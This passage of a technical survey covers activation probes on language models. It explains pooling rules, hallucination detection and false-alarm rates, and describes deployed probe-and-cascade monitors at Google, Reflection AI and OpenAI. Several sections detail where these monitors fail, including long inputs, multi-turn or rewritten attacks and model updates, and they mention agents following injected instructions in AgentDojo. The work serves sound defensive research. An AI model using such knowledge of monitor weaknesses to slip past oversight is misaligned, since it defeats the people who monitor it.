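| Mean | Raises the mean by 0.002 | Standard deviation of 0.01 | 0.56 |
| Maximum | Best signal token: 3.5 | Highest noise token: 3.9 | 0.61 |
| Mean of the top 10 | Raises the mean by 0.07 | Standard deviation of 0.12 | 0.65 |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | Highest value at the signal: 2.6 | Highest value elsewhere: 2.2 | 0.9 |
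| Maximum of ten-token means | Signal window: 2.0 | Highest noise window: 1.2 | Above 0.99 |

With mean pooling, the signal shifts the text's score by only 0.2 standard deviations. Max pooling does little better, because the highest of 9,990 noise scores tends to be higher than the highest of ten signal scores, even with the signal scores shifted up by 2. Max pooling would do much better on a text of 100 tokens, since the highest of 100 noise scores averages only 2.5. It would also do well on the 10,000-token text if the probe separated single tokens more cleanly. With a shift of 4, for example, the highest signal score would be about 5.5.

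The ten-token window succeeds because averaging leaves the signal at 2 and reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of √10, to 0.32. The signal is then 6.3 standard deviations above zero, while the highest noise window is at 3.7. This advantage is lost if the window is the wrong length. With w = 100, the signal window has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the signal is only two standard deviations above zero, the same as for a single token.

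If the ten signal tokens are scattered through the text, a window usually contains only one of them. That window's mean rises by 0.2, far below the noise maximum of 1.2. Mean, maximum and top-k pooling ignore token order, so their results stay the same. Top-k pooling is now the best rule in the table, but its AUC is only 0.65. A better token-level probe would help more than a different pooling rule.

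Correlated noise also makes window averages less reliable. If the correlation between neighbouring scores is 0.5 and halves with each further token, a ten-token mean has a standard deviation of 0.51 instead of 0.32. The highest mean from a noise window then rises to about 1.9, almost level with the signal. Real token scores probably correlate in this way, because neighbouring activations share much of their context.

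Noise can also affect a whole text. Every token of a harmless lecture on computer security may score higher than the tokens of a recipe, which raises both the mean and the maximum. Subtracting the text's mean score from each token's score removes this offset and barely weakens a sparse signal, since ten signal tokens raise the mean by only 0.002. But it would also remove a signal that runs through the entire text.

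### Learning from labels on whole texts

Token labels like those of Obeso and colleagues are expensive to produce. More often, researchers know only that an answer contains an error, and the probe has to learn which tokens justify the label. Statisticians call this multiple instance learning. Each text is a "bag" of tokens, which is positive if it contains at least one positive token and negative otherwise.

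With max pooling, training repeats these steps:

1. Score every token in a text with the current weights.
2. Select the token with the highest score.
3. Compute the loss from that score and the label of the text.
4. Change the weights to reduce the loss.

At first the selected tokens are more or less arbitrary. Suppose the probe begins by selecting commas, which occur in correct and incorrect answers alike. The positive texts raise the commas' scores and the negative texts lower them. Negative texts don't lower the scores of activations that occur only at invented names, so after enough updates these scores exceed those of the commas, and training concentrates on the invented names.

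The same mechanism rewards anything else that is more common in the positive texts, such as a phrase the model tends to use when it answers hard questions. The assumption that a positive text contains only a few positive tokens is also doubtful for language models, because attention can copy traces of an error into many later tokens.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trained two classifiers of the same family to sort statements as true, false or neither, one on bags of tokens and the other on the last token alone. The classifier trained on bags did better in 46 of the 48 combinations of 16 models and three datasets.

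### HaMI

Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, applied multiple instance learning to hallucinations. Their method, HaMI, gives every token a score from a small two-layer network and averages the top k scores, where k is a tenth of the answer's length, rounded down, plus one. For one hallucinated and one correct answer, the loss is

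loss = 1 − (top-k mean of the hallucinated answer) + (top-k mean of the correct answer)

In the correct answer, the top k tokens are those that most resemble a hallucination, so the network learns from the hardest negatives. A second term, (sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁)², penalises abrupt changes in score between neighbouring tokens.

The researchers tested HaMI on four question-answering benchmarks with three models, which had 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters. It had a higher AUC than SAPLMA, an earlier classifier applied to the last token, in all 12 combinations. The advantage ranged from 0.002 to 0.093 and was below 0.025 in ten of the 12. With about 400 test questions per benchmark, differences that small could be due to chance.

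A fuller version also uses the consistency of the model's answers. The researchers sampled several answers to each question, measured the share P that agreed with the answer being tested, and multiplied each activation by 1 + P. On the TriviaQA question set, this raised the 8-billion-parameter model's AUC from 0.854 to 0.897. The same version reached 0.890 with only the last token, so most of the gain did not depend on token selection. Across four such comparisons, token selection added 0.007 to 0.030 to the AUC.

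These answers hardly test the method's main idea. They averaged 10 to 17.5 tokens in those comparisons, so k was usually 2. If a 500-token answer's only error were a three-token name, k would be 51 and the average would include at least 48 correct tokens.

### Feature-wise max pooling

HaMI scores each token separately, so it cannot combine one kind of evidence from one token with another kind from elsewhere. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, return to an older design that can. A first layer with learned weights W computes 256 features for each token, and the probe takes the maximum of each feature over the tokens before it computes a score:

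uᵢ = ReLU(Wᵀhᵢ)

vⱼ = max uᵢⱼ, over all tokens i

z = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₂₅₆v₂₅₆

One feature might respond to a doubtful date and another to a hedging phrase 300 tokens later, and z can depend on both. The structure resembles MultiMax, except that a weight wⱼ can be negative, so a feature can also count as evidence that an answer is correct.

Max pooling works better when applied to the network's features than to raw activations. When Fujikawa and Sato took the maximum of each raw activation coordinate and then applied the network, max pooling did worse than mean pooling in nine of 12 comparisons. When they computed the features first, it did better in all 12. For the 70-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA, computing the features first raised the AUC of max pooling from 0.880 to 0.937 but hardly changed that of mean pooling. These results fit the earlier observation that a single residual-stream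 coordinate has little meaning of its own.

#### How averaging shrinks the gradient

Mean pooling weakens a sparse signal during training as well as in the final score. Suppose a feature is active on 3 of 300 tokens, with similar activations at all three. Under max pooling, the gradient for the feature's weights is proportional to the activation of the highest-scoring token. Under mean pooling, it is proportional to the sum of the three activations divided by 300, which is about 100 times smaller. The 297 inactive tokens add nothing to the sum but still count in the denominator.

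Fujikawa and Sato's theorem generalises this:

‖∇z_max‖² / ‖∇z_mean‖² ≥ 1 / Σⱼ πⱼφⱼ²κⱼ²

The left side is the ratio of the squared sizes of the two gradients for the same text and weights. On the right, φⱼ is the share of tokens on which feature j is active, and πⱼ is the feature's share of the squared max-pooling gradient. The factor κⱼ corrects for differences in the size of the activations. It is 1 if the winning token has the largest activation among the active tokens, and it was close to 1 in practice. If every feature were active on 1% of the tokens and κ were 1, the ratio would be at least 10,000.

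A larger gradient means that a small update on one text moves that text's score further in the right direction, but the theorem does not show that max pooling produces a better probe. It does not account for real training, where many texts update the same weights and their effects can conflict. It also holds for features unrelated to hallucination. In addition, the researchers trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so largely cancels any uniform difference in gradient size.

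The trained probes' features were not very sparse either. A typical feature was active on 71% to 100% of the tokens in short answers and about half the tokens in long ones. The measured ratio of squared gradients had a median of about 3 to 6 on short answers and 16 to 18 on long ones. These ratios agree with the direction of the theorem but are far from the extreme case.

#### Results on short and long answers

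Fujikawa and Sato took short answers from four benchmarks, TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and the biomedical BioASQ. They took long answers, with a median length of about 740 tokens, from the data of Obeso and colleagues. The table gives the AUC, which for short answers is the average over the four benchmarks.

| Method | Short, 8B | Short, 12B | Short, 70B | Long, 8B | Long, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
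| Last-token probe | 0.824 | 0.849 | 0.889 | 0.623 | 0.633 |
| HaMI | 0.825 | 0.870 | 0.876 | 0.711 | 0.665 |
| HaMI with sampled answers | 0.877 | 0.889 | 0.885 | 0.711 | 0.663 |
| Attention pooling | 0.848 | 0.877 | 0.879 | 0.769 | 0.732 |
| Mean pooling of features | 0.847 | 0.882 | 0.879 | 0.759 | 0.739 |
| Log-sum-exp pooling | 0.851 | 0.888 | 0.893 | 0.784 | 0.752 |
| Max pooling of features | 0.866 | 0.897 | 0.900 | 0.783 | 0.739 |

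On short answers, max pooling beat mean pooling for every model and benchmark, by 1.5 to 2.1 points on average. It roughly matched the version of HaMI that samples extra answers, which took 7 to 34 times as long from prompt to score. Max pooling added about 0.5% to the time the model took to generate the answer.

Simple rules sometimes did as well. On BioASQ with the 70-billion-parameter model, SAPLMA scored 0.900, the last-token probe 0.888, and max pooling 0.884. In these runs, HaMI without extra samples did worse than SAPLMA on all four benchmarks for the largest model, so the advantage that Niu and colleagues reported does not seem robust.

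On long answers, every method that used all the tokens clearly beat the last-token probe. Max and mean pooling tied for the larger model, and log-sum-exp pooling was slightly better than both. The labels may be one reason for the tie. An answer counted as hallucinated if at least 10% of its checked entities were unsupported, and the median answer had 13 or 14 checked entities, so a typical answer with a single invented name counted as negative. A label based on the share of errors suits mean pooling, and the experiment provides little evidence about answers with one error.

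Max pooling was also sensitive to the type of question. When Fujikawa and Sato trained on three benchmarks and tested on the fourth, the AUC of max pooling fell by 3.6 points on average and by 12 in the worst case. The average drop was 4.0 points for mean pooling and 1.9 for HaMI with sampled answers.

Max pooling can run while the model writes, because the probe only has to keep the highest value of each feature so far. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) uses this running maximum to track a probe's score through a model's reasoning. However, a feature's maximum can never fall, so when the model corrects itself, the probe cannot offset the earlier evidence unless another feature responds to the correction.

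### Attention probes and simpler rules

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested attention probes on two collections of datasets, using activations from two small Gemma models. Their probe has several heads, each with its own query and value vector, and adds a learned position term to the query score:

aⱼ ∝ exp(q·hⱼ + pj)

A large positive p makes the probe give more weight to tokens near the end of the text. If p is zero, position has no effect, and if q is also zero, all tokens have equal weight. The researchers started with q at zero, so training began from something close to mean pooling. *ReLope* (2026) starts its attention probe in nearly the same way.

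Mean pooling usually beat the last token on the collection that Gallifant and colleagues had used, which includes topic, sentiment and intent classification. The last token usually did better on datasets from Gurnee and colleagues, though some of those may favour it by design. For example, the texts for compound words end in the phrase that the probe has to recognise.

With eight heads, the attention probe mostly beat mean pooling on both collections. With one head, its results on the first collection were mixed. On the second collection, even eight heads were not clearly better than using the last token. An attention probe can imitate the last-token rule by making p very large, but it has to learn to do so from limited data.

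The training method also affected the comparison. EleutherAI trained attention probes with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and the simpler probes with LBFGS, an algorithm that suits small convex problems. On the first collection, the eight-head probe beat mean pooling every time when both used AdamW, but only most of the time when mean pooling used LBFGS. A carelessly trained baseline could therefore exaggerate the benefit of attention. EleutherAI concludes that attention probes are mostly comparable to whichever simple rule is better for the dataset. They are still useful to someone who does not know in advance which rule that will be.

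Other comparisons have no consistent winner either. Hazenoot and colleagues got their best result on environmental topics with the last token and on social and governance topics with max pooling. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the last token beat max pooling in every case, and small gains from mean pooling on sentiment were not statistically significant. But that study fitted its directions at the last token and applied them to every token. The result shows that these directions transfer badly to other positions, and directions trained on all tokens might have done better.

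Mean pooling can also look like a different method from using the last token when the two differ only in scale. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used pairs of prompts that differed only in a final "Yes" or "No". Tokens in these models can't attend to later tokens, so all the earlier activations were identical within each pair and cancelled in the subtraction. The mean-pooled difference was therefore the last-token difference divided by the length of the prompt.

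A probe can rank examples well and still give inaccurate probabilities, which matters to anyone who reads a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's forecasts would turn out to be correct. Attention probes ranked the forecasts well but were persistently overconfident. Covariance probes, which pool products of pairs of learned projections instead of single values, ranked them about as well and gave much more accurate probabilities.

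### Do attention weights show where the evidence is?

Attention weights can suggest which tokens to inspect, but they don't reliably show which ones contain the evidence. A token's contribution to the score is its weight times its value, aⱼ(v·hⱼ). A token with a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.06, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 contributes 0.5. A heavily weighted token can also lower the score if its value is negative. Because the weights add up to 1, some tokens in a short text get a high weight even if the text contains no evidence.

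Plotting the contributions instead of the weights solves the arithmetic problem, but two others remain. An activation includes context from earlier tokens, so a high contribution from a full stop may reflect a false claim in the sentence before it. The probe may also rely on words that often appear with the property but don't express it. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) examined probes that identify how two things are related, such as a bridge that crosses a river. Its measure of each token's influence on the probe was often highest for relevant words like "crosses", and this happened more often than with the model's attention weights. But the measure was also high for "bridge", which often occurs with this relation without stating it.

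EleutherAI found the attention weights of single-head probes informative in some cases. On a dataset of short biographies, for example, a single-head probe attended to gender-related words. Probes with more heads were more accurate, but they spread their attention over more tokens, which made them harder to interpret from their weights.

Selecting the highest-scoring tokens has similar limits. Niu and colleagues show an example in which HaMI selects the words that contain the answer, but note that the selected tokens can be anywhere nearby, partly because of the smoothness term. Fujikawa and Sato leave locating errors to future work. A probe can have a good AUC on whole texts and still select the wrong words, so a probe meant to highlight errors needs a test set in which people or a reliable checker have marked the tokens.

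## Long inputs, rare positives and false alarms

When a single token can decide the verdict on a whole text, every harmless token is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose each token of a harmless text has a chance q of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. A probe that uses the highest token score then flags a text of n tokens with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For q = 1 in 100,000, this gives:

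| Length in tokens | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers recall. To bring the chance of a false alarm on the million-token text back to 1%, q has to fall to about 1 in 100 million. If the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the threshold has to rise from 4.3 to 5.6. A decisive token whose score averages 5, with the same noise, exceeds the lower threshold 77% of the time and the higher one only 27%.

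Real token scores are not independent. Gao (2026) shows in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that, however the scores depend on each other, the chance of at least one false alarm in n tokens is between q and nq, where q is the false alarm rate per token. If scores rose and fell together in blocks of ten tokens, a million tokens would give only 100,000 separate chances for a false alarm, and the probe would flag 63% of such texts.

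*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* describes a real example, the Iris Cyber Probe, which Reflection AI built for its Beam model. In the paper's test set, the probe flagged 0.80% of the chunks in entirely harmless sessions and 5.44% of the sessions. The published rates imply about 13 chunks per harmless session, so if errors were independent, roughly 10% of those sessions would have been flagged. The false alarms therefore seem to cluster in certain sessions, although differences in session length could explain part of the gap.

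### One positive in 10,000 inputs

Suppose one input in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 90% of the harmful inputs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. A million inputs include 100 harmful ones, of which the probe flags 90. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags, or 0.9%, are right. For half the flags to be right if the probe still caught 90% of the harmful inputs, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000.

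AUC can hide this problem. It averages recall over all false positive rates, so the range below 0.01% contributes at most 0.0001 to the total. A probe with zero recall in that range and perfect recall above it would have an AUC of 0.9999, but would be useless to someone who can tolerate only one false alarm per 10,000 harmless inputs.

Gao found a less extreme example in an experiment with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents encounter malicious instructions in the data they work with. The probe had to predict whether an agent would carry out those instructions. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole case. The probe's AUC was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Gao treats the result as provisional because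 the experiment was planned to include at least 40 such cases.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found that when positives are also rare in the training data, keeping many negatives works better on average than discarding most of them to balance the classes.

### Choosing a threshold

Developers should set the threshold using harmless data that the probe was not trained on, and they should count false positives in the unit that a false alarm disrupts. If an alarm interrupts a user's session, a developer who wants to interrupt at most 1% of harmless sessions has to measure the highest score in each session. A limit of 1% per message would allow far more interruptions.

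Gao sets out how much data this takes. The simplest rule puts the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless sessions. This fails if all m sessions happen to score below the level that a share α of harmless sessions exceeds, which has a probability of (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep the risk of failure below δ, the developer needs

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With δ = 5%, a 5% limit on false alarms requires at least 59 harmless sessions, a 1% limit at least 299, and a 0.01% limit at least about 30,000. With more data, the developer can set the threshold at the second or third highest score instead of the highest, and the lower threshold catches more positives. In another of Gao's experiments, a probe had an AUC of 0.874, but Gao set no threshold because the 23 independent negatives were too few to guarantee even a 10% limit.

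The guarantee also assumes that later inputs resemble the calibration data. On AgentDojo, Gao's thresholds for a 10% false-alarm limit produced false alarms in 18.7% to 20.0% of cases. The Iris probe's threshold was chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, but 19.3% (with a standard error of almost 9 percentage points) of harmless sessions from a company that specialises in testing models with attacks.

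A developer who can put a price on errors can choose the threshold that minimises the expected cost per input:

π · C_miss · FNR + (1 − π) · C_alarm · FPR

Here π is the share of inputs that are harmful, C_miss and C_alarm are the penalties for one missed positive and one false alarm, and FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates.

### The Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues faced both long inputs and rare positives. They trained probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on 3,175 examples, none of them long, and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. The long harmless prompts combined ordinary coding requests with large amounts of public code, and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The long harmful prompts were built similarly, from harmful requests and code.

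The researchers deliberately made the validation and test data different. The harmless validation prompts were unrelated to coding, while the harmless test prompts were all about coding. Both sets came from a different Google product than the harmless training prompts. The data used to set the thresholds included no long prompts.

The thresholds minimised a weighted average of error rates. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. Because the weights apply to rates rather than numbers of errors, one missed attack would count as much as about 1,000 false alarms on ordinary traffic if one input in 10,000 were an attack.

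Training a nonlinear probe can give different results depending on its random starting weights, so the researchers trained each design with 100 random seeds and kept the probe with the lowest validation error. This lowered the test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with the median seed. The choice of design mattered more, since the median seeds of the best design and the mean-pooled linear probe differed by 3.9 points.

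| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean pooling | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax, trained as an attention probe | 0.0% | 43.97% | 21.93% |
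| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.14% |
| Rolling-window attention probe (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Mean pooling and ordinary attention missed attacks because the harmless code diluted the signal. The two MultiMax probes raised false alarms because their scores tend to rise with length and their thresholds came from short prompts. Other MultiMax variants did much better, missing at most 1.7% of long attacks and flagging 1.9% to 7.8% of long harmless prompts.

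The selected probe computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The researchers chose this probe after seeing the test results, so its scores may be slightly inflated, but it beat the mean-pooled linear probe in every resampled comparison.

The selected probe flagged 10 of 812 long harmless prompts, a rate of 1.23%. If one long prompt in 10,000 were an attack, only about one flag in 130 would be an actual attack. The test is also far too small to establish a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, even for the attention probe that flagged none of the harmless prompts.

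A probe can have a low weighted error and still fail almost completely on one kind of input. The mean-pooled linear probe missed nearly every long attack, yet its weighted error was only 6.18%. A developer who cares about long inputs should look at the error rates on those inputs separately.

#### Training on long prompts

Training on long prompts cut the attention probe's misses from 87.88% to 1.34%, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The main obstacle was memory. If each activation had 5,000 two-byte coordinates, the activations from a million-token prompt at a single layer would take up 10 gigabytes. The full set of activations did not fit into the memory of Google's accelerator chips, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out during training.

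Training on long prompts takes more resources, but it reduced the weighted error from 3.53% to 2.38%. The selected probe reached 2.64% without any long training prompts, so a better pooling rule achieved most of the same gain.

The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. After about 2,500 designs, it produced a probe with an error of 2.53%. Some of the designs it found were similar to MultiMax. The final probe was trained only on short prompts, but the search used some long prompts to score candidates, so the probe's ability to handle long inputs did not come from training on short prompts alone.

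#### What remained weak

The selected probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation and 42% of harmful requests that another model had rewritten to make them harder to recognise. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 14% and 21%, respectively. The selected probe also wrongly flagged 7% of single harmless security questions and 11% of longer harmless conversations about security. The researchers suspect that wrong labels account for some of the errors. They also say that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

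### Cascades

A cascade runs a probe on every input and a language model only on inputs where the probe's score is inconclusive. It accepts inputs that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper threshold, and passes the rest to the language model, whose decision is final.

In the base-rate example, suppose the language model checks all 10,089 inputs that the probe flagged. If it recognises 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, about 86 correct flags and 100 false alarms remain. The share of correct flags rises from 0.9% to 46%, and the language model processes only 1% of the traffic. This assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. If the language model tends to wrongly flag the same harmless inputs as the probe, more false alarms will remain.

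To find good thresholds for Gemini, Kramár and colleagues started with a cascade that sends every input to the language model. They then let the probe handle more inputs, working inward from the lowest and highest probe scores. At each step, they extended whichever end added the least error per call saved. With Flash as the language model, the best cascade had a lower error than either Flash or the probe alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash on everything. The paper gives the share of inputs sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

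The probe can improve on Flash because it is sometimes right where Flash is wrong. However, the margins of error were wide, and the researchers identified the best point on the curve using the test data. The evidence for the cost saving is much stronger than that for higher accuracy.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) studied cascades on a broader task. They used examples written by GPT-4o to train probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. They then tested the probes on six other datasets, most of them with text written by people.

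The best probes had an average AUC above 0.91. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most of the language models could be used alone where false alarms directly affect users. They suggest using probes as a first filter with a false positive rate of 20% to 40%, where recall is much higher. When positives are rare, such a filter sends at least a fifth of all traffic to the second stage.

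The cascade ranks the inputs by probe score, sends the share closest to the median to a language model, and averages the two scores. Using a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama on 40% of the inputs in this way worked as well as using it alone on all of them. Some cascades did better than both the probe and the language model they combined, but none did better than the strongest language model, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B.

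Choosing inputs near the median made sense because half of the examples in every test set were positive, so the median lay roughly between the two classes. If one input in 10,000 were positive, the median would be the score of a typical harmless input, and the language model would be used on inputs whose class was hardly in doubt. A monitor for rare positives needs to select inputs that score near the alarm threshold instead, as the Gemini cascade does.

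The pooling results also differed from Gemini's. Attention, softmax-weighted and mean pooling did best overall, while using only the last token did badly. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it. If so, the signal is not sparse across tokens.

Individual words could still cause errors in the attention probe. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not after the researchers deleted the word "emergency". Humour and harmless surrounding text sometimes lowered the scores of serious requests. Examples from the probe's intended setting helped considerably. As few as 32 raised the average AUC, and with more, the probes outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model.

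### What a probe costs to run

A linear probe on activations with 8,192 coordinates needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. A language model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, or a million times as many. The probe's figure excludes the work of computing the activations, which the monitored model does anyway. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that linear probes detected attempts to get around a model's safeguards about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, with almost no extra computation.

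A probe can slow a live service more than the amount of computation it needs would suggest, because the system may have to wait for the probe's score before releasing each token. Reflection AI measured this with Beam running on four GPUs and 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared one of these GPUs, output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. With a fifth GPU dedicated to the probe, output fell by only 0.6%, but output per GPU was about 20% lower.

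### Monitors in use in 2026

The study by Kramár and colleagues informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that both Google DeepMind and Anthropic have deployed cascades that start with a probe. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar cascade for monitoring the company's own AI agents. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, further automated investigation and finally a human response.

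Public evidence on how well these systems work is limited. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of attempts to defeat a set of safeguards. No attack obtained answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. This result applies to the safeguards as a whole, so it does not show how much a probe contributes.

The Iris probe is the best-documented recent example. Unlike Google's selected probe, it was trained directly on long sessions, the longest of which had about 221,000 tokens. It has about 350,000 trainable weights and keeps a running summary of the session, which it updates at every token. A language model labelled more than a million chunks of these sessions as harmful or harmless. In each chunk, the loss gives the most weight to the highest-scoring tokens. In harmless chunks, these tokens are the most likely to cause a false alarm,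 so training lowers their scores the most.

Training on labels for individual chunks helped the probe locate harm but did not make it better at recognising harmful sessions. Reflection AI compared chunk labels with a single label per session, using a version of AUC that covers only false positive rates up to 10%. With the same training settings, chunk labels raised the score for finding harmful requests from 0.64 to 0.90. For whole sessions, the single label gave a slightly higher score, 0.96 against 0.95.

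Recall depended heavily on the threshold. Tightening the false-alarm limit from 5% to 1% of harmless validation sessions reduced the share of harmful chunks the probe caught from 93.1% to 65.0%. At the 5% limit, the probe raised no alarm in 168 of the 2,828 harmful sessions, and in another 795 its first alarm came after the first harmful chunk.

At the 5% setting, the probe caught far more harmful chunks than Kimi K3, a large language model used as a classifier, which caught 72.7%. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because its training data came from the same labelling process as the test labels, while Kimi K3 had only a prompt and one call per chunk. On single requests from a separate benchmark, all three language models tested did better than the probe at low false positive rates.

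Reflection AI also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The probe reduced the share of all attempts that both succeeded and escaped detection from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, it missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful goals. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so the test does not show how well the probe would work against someone trying to evade it.

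Changes to the monitored model can also make a probe less reliable. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe is tied to the activations of one version of a model, while developers routinely fine-tune their models or compress them by storing the weights with fewer bits. Even if a probe still ranks inputs well after an update, a small shift in its scores can change the false positive rate by a large factor, so developers need to recheck the threshold on fresh harmless data.

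## Control tests: could the probe score well for the wrong reason?

High accuracy on held-out data shows that something in the activations predicts the label, but that may not be the property the label names. The probe may have memorised which words go with which label. A search through thousands of neurons will find some that match the labels by chance. A giveaway word or the length of the text may be enough to predict the label. Activations from an untrained model might also work nearly as well. Each of these errors needs its own control, because a control that reveals one often misses the others.

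### Memorised words

Grammar offers a simple example of memorising. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can do well by recognising the word and recalling its usual tag, even if the activations contain nothing about grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far a probe can get in this way. They worked with ELMo, a language model that predates today's large transformers, and with a set of 45 tags. Their control has four steps:

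1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. If "run" draws "adjective", it counts as an adjective in both "a run" and "they run".
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations with these random tags.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

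The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing each word's tag. It can do no better than chance on words that were not in the training data.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

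The large hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so better memorising could easily explain its tiny advantage on the real tags. Even the linear probe memorised a great deal. Researchers usually restrained probes with hidden layers by using dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training, but it did not reliably help. A smaller hidden layer, a suitable L2 penalty or, for this task, fewer training examples helped more reliably.

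Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier for a probe to recognise the word itself.

The random-tag control is supposed to measure only what the probe learns on its own, so the choice of activations should not matter. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, checked this with GPT-2, an early transformer from OpenAI, and an untrained copy with random weights. A linear probe reached 48.75% on random tags with the trained model and 35.76% with the untrained copy. A probe with hidden layers reached 69.58% and 45.71%. Control accuracy therefore also depends on how easily words can be identified from the activations.

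The two controls can rank methods in opposite orders. Li and colleagues also tested a method that trains a prompt for the model instead of a separate probe. It had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, but on the random-weight model it barely beat always answering with the most common tag. Selectivity is therefore most useful for comparing probes on the same activations. A difference in selectivity between two layers or two models is hard to interpret.

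Researchers still use the control task; *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026), for instance, applies it to probes on SAE latents. A k-sparse probe has too few weights to memorise many words, but the choice of neurons gives it another kind of freedom.

### Chance matches among 10,000 neurons

Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons whose values are pure noise, and a researcher has 100 labelled texts, half of them positive. Each neuron's correlation with the labels averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√100 = 0.1. The chance that it is above 0.39 or below −0.39 is about 1 in 16,000. With 10,000 neurons, there is nearly an even chance that at least one falls outside that range, so the best neuron typically has a correlation of about 0.4, positive or negative.

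That neuron labels about 66% of the 100 texts correctly. If the researcher adds up the ten best neurons, each multiplied by the sign of its correlation, the sum labels about 88% correctly. On new texts, both would be right half the time.

Cross-validation does not help if researchers select the neurons first. In cross-validation, they divide the texts into, say, five folds and score each fold with a probe trained on the other four. If they have already picked the ten neurons using all 100 texts, those neurons match the labels in the held-out folds too, and the score stays at about 88%. If they pick the neurons again each time, using only the four training folds, the score falls to about 50%.

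The same goes for every other choice that depends on the data, such as the layer, the value of k, the pooling rule and the penalty strength. Mehrafarin and Konstas chose their penalty by a second round of cross-validation inside the training folds. They also kept all activations from one question in the same fold, because activations from one chain of reasoning resemble each other. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) even computes the standardisation and the principal components from the training folds alone.

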